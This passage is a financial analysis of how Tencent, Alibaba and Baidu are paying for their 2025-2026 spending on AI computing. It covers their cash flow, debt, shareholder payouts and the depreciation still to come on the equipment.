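Tencent has less evidence that its spending will pay off, and its best example so far is WorkBuddy. More than 10 million people use it each day, and Lau said its revenue had reached a yearly rate of over $500 million in the week before the November results, 李 reported. That is about RMB 3.3 billion a year, while Tencent's capital expenditure was RMB 81.4 billion in a single quarter. But WorkBuddy hardly existed a year before, and it doesn't have to pay for all of the equipment, because advertising, games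 and cloud customers use some of it too. Tencent probably spent too little in 2025, when it had to ration chips among its own customers. Its spending in late 2026 makes sense only if use of its AI products keeps growing quickly through 2027 and people pay for much more of that use than they do now.

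## How the spending is paid for

In the June and September quarters of 2026, Alibaba and Tencent together spent RMB 162 billion more than their operations brought in. They covered the gap with savings and loans. Both can probably afford to continue through 2027, but they have not yet deducted much of the cost from their profits.

### From surplus to deficit

All three companies had positive free cash flow in the December quarter: RMB 34.0 billion at Tencent, RMB 11.3 billion at Alibaba and RMB 0.6 billion at Baidu. The table covers Tencent and Alibaba, in billions of RMB. Alibaba's March-quarter figure is its result for the full financial year minus its result for the first nine months. The dash marks an omitted figure.

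| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | −21.8 | 58.5 |
| December 2025 | 11.3 | 34.0 |
| March 2026 | −17.3 | – |
| June 2026 | −44.7 | −13.8 |
| September 2026 | −34.5 | −69.1 |

Alibaba had positive free cash flow in only one of the six quarters between April 2025 and September 2026, the December quarter. That quarter is usually good for cash because it includes Singles' Day, China's biggest online sale, so comparing it with the June quarter of 2026 exaggerates the decline. Alibaba had already run a free cash flow deficit of RMB 18.8 billion in the June quarter of 2025.

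Baidu's small surplus came at the end of a year in which its free cash flow fell by RMB 28.2 billion, from RMB 13.1 billion in 2024 to minus RMB 15.1 billion in 2025. Higher capital expenditure explains only RMB 3.9 billion of the fall. The rest came from Baidu's operations, which generated RMB 21.2 billion of cash in 2024 but used RMB 3.0 billion in 2025, although they generated cash again in the second half.

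### Why Alibaba's cash flow fell

Alibaba blamed quick commerce for the fall in the December quarter and cloud infrastructure for the deficits in June and September 2026. For the financial year to March 2026, it blamed both. The cash flow figures support this account.

In the December quarter, Alibaba's cash from operations fell by RMB 34.9 billion from a year earlier, to RMB 36.0 billion. The company spent RMB 6.0 billion less on equipment, which reduced the fall in free cash flow. Spending on data centres therefore did not cause that fall, although spending on the Qwen app and other AI services could have contributed by reducing cash from operations.

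In the June quarter, by contrast, Alibaba's operations brought in RMB 22.9 billion, RMB 2.3 billion more than a year earlier, but free cash flow worsened by RMB 25.9 billion because capital expenditure rose so much. In the September quarter, the free cash flow deficit grew by RMB 12.6 billion from a year earlier, according to 金融界, while capital expenditure rose by about RMB 19 billion. So cash from operations must have improved by roughly RMB 6 billion, probably because delivery losses had shrunk.

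### Tencent's prepayments

Tencent's free cash flow fell from RMB 58.5 billion in the September quarter of 2025 (Tencent, 2025) to negative RMB 69.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Operations brought in only RMB 2.6 billion in the later quarter, while Tencent paid RMB 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, RMB 4.6 billion for media content and RMB 2.0 billion for leases (钛媒体, *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元*, 2026).

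Operations brought in so little cash because Tencent prepaid about RMB 86 billion for computing power. If it made no such prepayments a year earlier, they account for roughly two thirds of the fall in free cash flow. The rest is due to capital expenditure payments, which rose by RMB 45 billion.

Without the prepayments, Tencent's free cash flow was RMB 37.6 billion in the June quarter and RMB 16.9 billion in the September quarter. Excluding them entirely is too generous, because Tencent did pay the money and needs the computing power, but counting several years of computing in one quarter, as the headline figure does, is too harsh. If the RMB 137 billion prepaid in the two quarters covers four years, the cost spread evenly is about RMB 8.6 billion a quarter. Free cash flow would then have been positive in both quarters, at about RMB 29 billion and RMB 8 billion, though this would still have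 left Tencent with little cash to spare by September.

Tencent's balance sheet suggests it will use much of the prepaid computing power over several years. Long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets, which mostly cover periods more than a year away, rose from RMB 24.5 billion to RMB 91.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent doesn't say how much of the increase was for computing, but nothing else in its accounts explains a rise this large.

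Tencent also owed suppliers RMB 175.6 billion at the end of June, RMB 54.5 billion more than in December. Delaying payment helps cash flow only until the bills fall due.

### Reserves and debt

Alibaba reported RMB 560.2 billion of cash and other liquid investments at the end of December 2025, and Baidu reported RMB 294.1 billion of cash and investments. The totals are not comparable because Baidu's includes about RMB 55 billion of long-term investments, such as stakes in other companies. The next table excludes those investments and shows Alibaba's and Baidu's positions at the end of December 2025 and Tencent's at the end of June 2026, in billions of RMB.

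| | Cash, deposits and similar | Loans, notes and bonds | Net cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 560.2 | 262.7 | 297.4 |
| Tencent | 511.2 | 453.0 | 58.2 |
| Baidu | 239.4 | 89.5 | 149.8 |

Baidu had the most net cash for its size, enough to cover its 2025 capital expenditure twelve times. But in the first half of 2026 it was spending at more than twice the 2025 rate.

Alibaba's reserves fell by about a fifth, from RMB 597.1 billion in March 2025 to RMB 474.5 billion in June 2026. If its debt stayed at the December level, its net cash in June was about RMB 212 billion.

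#### How Tencent became a net borrower

Tencent's net cash fell from RMB 146.9 billion to RMB 58.2 billion in the June quarter. The main direct causes were dividends and share buybacks, not AI spending. The annual dividend of RMB 41.6 billion accounted for nearly half of the RMB 88.7 billion fall, buybacks for roughly another RMB 15 billion, and negative free cash flow for RMB 13.8 billion. The remaining RMB 18 billion or so probably went mostly on acquisitions and other investments. For example, Tencent's music subsidiary paid RMB 8.0 billion in cash for an audio company during the first half of the year.

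Tencent could have covered most of those payments from its operations if it had not been spending so heavily on computing. The link to AI was much more direct in the September quarter, when net cash fell by another RMB 71.9 billion and free cash flow was negative by almost as much. Tencent ended September with net debt of RMB 13.7 billion.

Tencent's net debt is less alarming than it sounds, because the company still had hundreds of billions of renminbi in cash and deposits, and the calculation excludes its stakes in other companies. At the end of June, its listed holdings were worth RMB 487.2 billion, and its unlisted holdings had a book value of RMB 387.9 billion.

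### Where the borrowed money came from

Alibaba raised about RMB 32 billion between April and December 2025 from two kinds of debt that investors can exchange for shares. Convertible notes, which investors can exchange for Alibaba shares, raised RMB 21.0 billion after the cost of contracts that limit the number of new shares. Exchangeable bonds, which investors can usually exchange for shares the issuer owns in another company, raised RMB 11.0 billion. Investors generally accept lower interest on such debt because they can gain if the shares rise.

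Alibaba was not short of money when it borrowed. In the December quarter, it repaid a net RMB 12.0 billion of bank loans, and its interest bill was only RMB 2.6 billion.

Baidu relied more on ordinary notes, which investors can't exchange for shares. The amount it owed on them rose from RMB 36.0 billion to RMB 55.6 billion during 2025. Financing activities brought in a net RMB 17.1 billion over the year, slightly more than Baidu's free cash flow deficit, so it covered the deficit with borrowed money and left most of its savings in place. Borrowing was cheap for Baidu because it earned RMB 8.6 billion of interest in 2025 and paid RMB 2.8 billion.

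Tencent's debt rose by RMB 65 billion in the first half of 2026. In June it issued about RMB 32 billion of notes:

| Amount | Interest rate | Repayment due |
|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | 5.00% | 2036 |
| $0.70 billion | 5.60% | 2046 |
| RMB 11 billion | 2.50% | 2036 |
| RMB 4 billion | 3.10% | 2056 |

Tencent could issue ten-year notes in renminbi at half the interest rate it paid in dollars. That is a large advantage for a company buying expensive equipment, because it can spread the cash cost over a longer period than the servers will last. The notes also show that lenders were not worried about Tencent's ability to repay them.

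Most of Tencent's extra borrowing was short-term, however. Its short-term renminbi bank loans rose from RMB 28 billion to RMB 70 billion in six months. Tencent can easily repay these loans from its deposits, but if it wanted to keep the cash, it would have to take out new loans at whatever rate banks were then charging.

### Buybacks and dividends

None of the three companies had stopped paying shareholders to fund AI, though Tencent and Alibaba had reduced their buybacks.

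Tencent raised its annual dividend by 18%, from HK$4.50 to HK$5.30 a share, but spent 36% less on buybacks in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Together, dividends and buybacks cost RMB 63 billion, down from RMB 71 billion. Tencent spent more on buybacks in June than in the first three months of the year, as its share price fell. It sold its new notes in the same month, so it was in effect borrowing while returning some money to shareholders.

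Those buybacks now look badly timed. Tencent paid an average of about HK$488 a share in the first half of the year. By 18 November the price was HK$372.8, down about 40% since January, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026). Further buybacks would be better value at that price if the AI spending pays off, but by November Tencent had less cash for them.

Alibaba paid RMB 33.7 billion in dividends and spent RMB 7.6 billion on buybacks between April and December 2025, when its free cash flow was minus RMB 29.3 billion. It therefore had to fund those payments from reserves and new debt. In the June 2026 quarter it bought back $162 million of shares, or about RMB 1.1 billion, less than half the quarterly average for those nine months.

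Baidu, by contrast, authorised up to $5 billion of buybacks in February 2026, to run until the end of 2028. It also adopted its first dividend policy and could make the first payment by the end of 2026. Spending the full $5 billion on buybacks would use about RMB 35 billion, nearly a quarter of Baidu's net cash at the end of 2025. Baidu can afford that, but it would have to draw on its savings unless its operations began producing much more cash.

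### The depreciation still to come

The next table shows the estimated yearly depreciation from one quarter's capital expenditure in 2026. The estimates are based on Alibaba's capital expenditure of RMB 67.7 billion in the June quarter and Tencent's of RMB 81.4 billion in the September quarter.

The estimate assumes that 80% of the money went on servers, chips and similar equipment, that the companies put the equipment to use at once, and that it has no resale value. The equipment lifespans of four, five and six years are also assumptions. The figures are in billions of RMB a year.

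| Life of the equipment | Alibaba, one quarter's purchases | Tencent, one quarter's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Five years | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Six years | 9.0 | 10.9 |

The 80% equipment share may be a little high for Tencent. The value of its property, equipment and construction projects rose by RMB 46.4 billion in the first half of 2026, after RMB 17.9 billion of depreciation. That implies about RMB 64 billion of additions, including buildings, or 76% of capital expenditure. If equipment lasts five years, a change of ten percentage points in its share changes yearly depreciation by RMB 1.4 billion at Alibaba and RMB 1.6 billion at Tencent. Buildings and other long-lived assets would add less than RMB 1 billion a year at either company if they lasted 20 years.

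#### Compared with cloud profit

Alibaba's cloud division made a profit of RMB 5.6 billion in the June quarter, or RMB 22.5 billion at a yearly rate. A year's depreciation on that quarter's purchases would equal 40% to 60% of the yearly figure, depending on how long the equipment lasts. At the September quarter's higher profit, it would equal 26% to 38%.

Depreciation grows quickly if spending continues. A full year at the average pace of the June and September quarters would cost RMB 236 billion and add about RMB 38 billion a year in depreciation, assuming a five-year life. The cloud division's profit was RMB 35 billion a year at the September quarter's rate, so the added depreciation would wipe it out if the new machines earned nothing.

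That is an extreme case, because customers are paying for the machines. Cloud profit after depreciation more than doubled in the year to September, even as Alibaba added equipment. Some older servers will also become fully depreciated. The calculation is more useful as a target. To keep profit where it is, Alibaba needs each year's purchases to bring in about RMB 38 billion a year after power and other running costs. Some of that could come from using AI in its shopping business.

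Tencent's cloud business earned RMB 5 billion in 2025. That is less than half of a year's depreciation on the equipment Tencent bought in the September quarter, whichever of the three useful lives is used. But Tencent also bought the equipment for advertising, games and its own models, and that depreciation equals 4% to 6% of the whole company's 2025 adjusted operating profit of RMB 280.7 billion.

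#### Tencent's costs after 2027

Lau said things would be much better from 2028, when Tencent expects to be paying less for equipment. Cash flow may well improve then, but depreciation will be near its highest. If Tencent pays RMB 65 billion a quarter from October 2026 to December 2027 and 80% goes on equipment with a five-year life, those purchases will add RMB 52 billion of depreciation a year. That is more than the RMB 42.8 billion increase in Tencent's adjusted operating profit in 2025.

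The prepayments will also reduce future profit. Tencent has already paid the cash, but it will deduct most of the expense as it uses the computing power. If the RMB 137 billion covers three to five years, the charge will be RMB 27 billion to RMB 46 billion a year. This is two to three and a half times the depreciation on the September quarter's capital expenditure, and it would not be recorded as depreciation. Tencent probably records such costs under technical infrastructure operations, a line that had already doubled from RMB 7.5 billion to RMB 15.2 billion in the June quarter.

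Analysts seem to expect the cost to build up over several years. The Chinese broker Guosen Securities cut its forecasts for Tencent's adjusted net profit by 2% for 2026, 9% for 2027 and 12% for 2028, 凤凰网 reported.

### Whether they can afford it

All three companies are unlikely to run out of money soon. Tencent's net debt in September was equal to less than three weeks of adjusted operating profit. In the June quarter, its interest and related expenses were RMB 3.2 billion, against adjusted operating profit of RMB 75.6 billion, and it earned more in interest than it paid. If it needed cash quickly, it could suspend dividends and buybacks, which cost about as much in the first half of 2026 as a quarter's payments for capital expenditure.

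Alibaba has somewhat more time before it becomes a net borrower. Its deficit averaged about RMB 40 billion in the June and September quarters. If its net cash was RMB 212 billion in June, it would reach zero in late 2027 at that rate, not counting dividends or any sales of investments. Alibaba would still have more than RMB 260 billion in cash at that point, and its e-commerce business earned RMB 39.7 billion in the June quarter.

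Baidu has ample savings but weaker earnings to replace them. Its net cash would pay for about six years of capital expenditure at the pace of early 2026. Alibaba and Tencent can rely on profitable businesses to rebuild their reserves if the returns from AI are disappointing. Baidu's main source of cash is search advertising, which is shrinking partly because of AI.

The more serious risk is that the companies will not earn enough from the equipment, even if they can pay for it. They can cut dividends or stop ordering servers within months, but if demand for AI levelled off in 2028, Alibaba and Tencent would still be deducting the cost of equipment bought in 2026 and 2027 from their profits until about 2032. 凤凰网 reports that Tencent has set neither a limit on its spending nor a date by which it should recover the money.

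Equipment could also lose value before the end of its accounting life, as Baidu's RMB 16.2 billion write-down showed. If Alibaba depreciates the equipment it bought in the June quarter over five years, RMB 32 billion of the original RMB 54 billion would still be on its books after two years. If cheaper and faster chips then halved what that equipment was worth to Alibaba, it would have to write off RMB 16 billion, nearly two quarters of cloud profit at the September rate. The write-off would use no cash, but it would mean that the yearly depreciation charges had greatly understated the cost of Alibaba's computing power.

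Tencent's investments offer less protection against such a setback than their size implies. Its listed holdings were worth RMB 800.8 billion in September 2025 and 39% less nine months later. Part of that fall may be due to Tencent selling shares, but share prices can also drop when a company needs to sell. An AI slump that hurt Tencent's own business would probably also reduce the value of its stakes in other technology companies.
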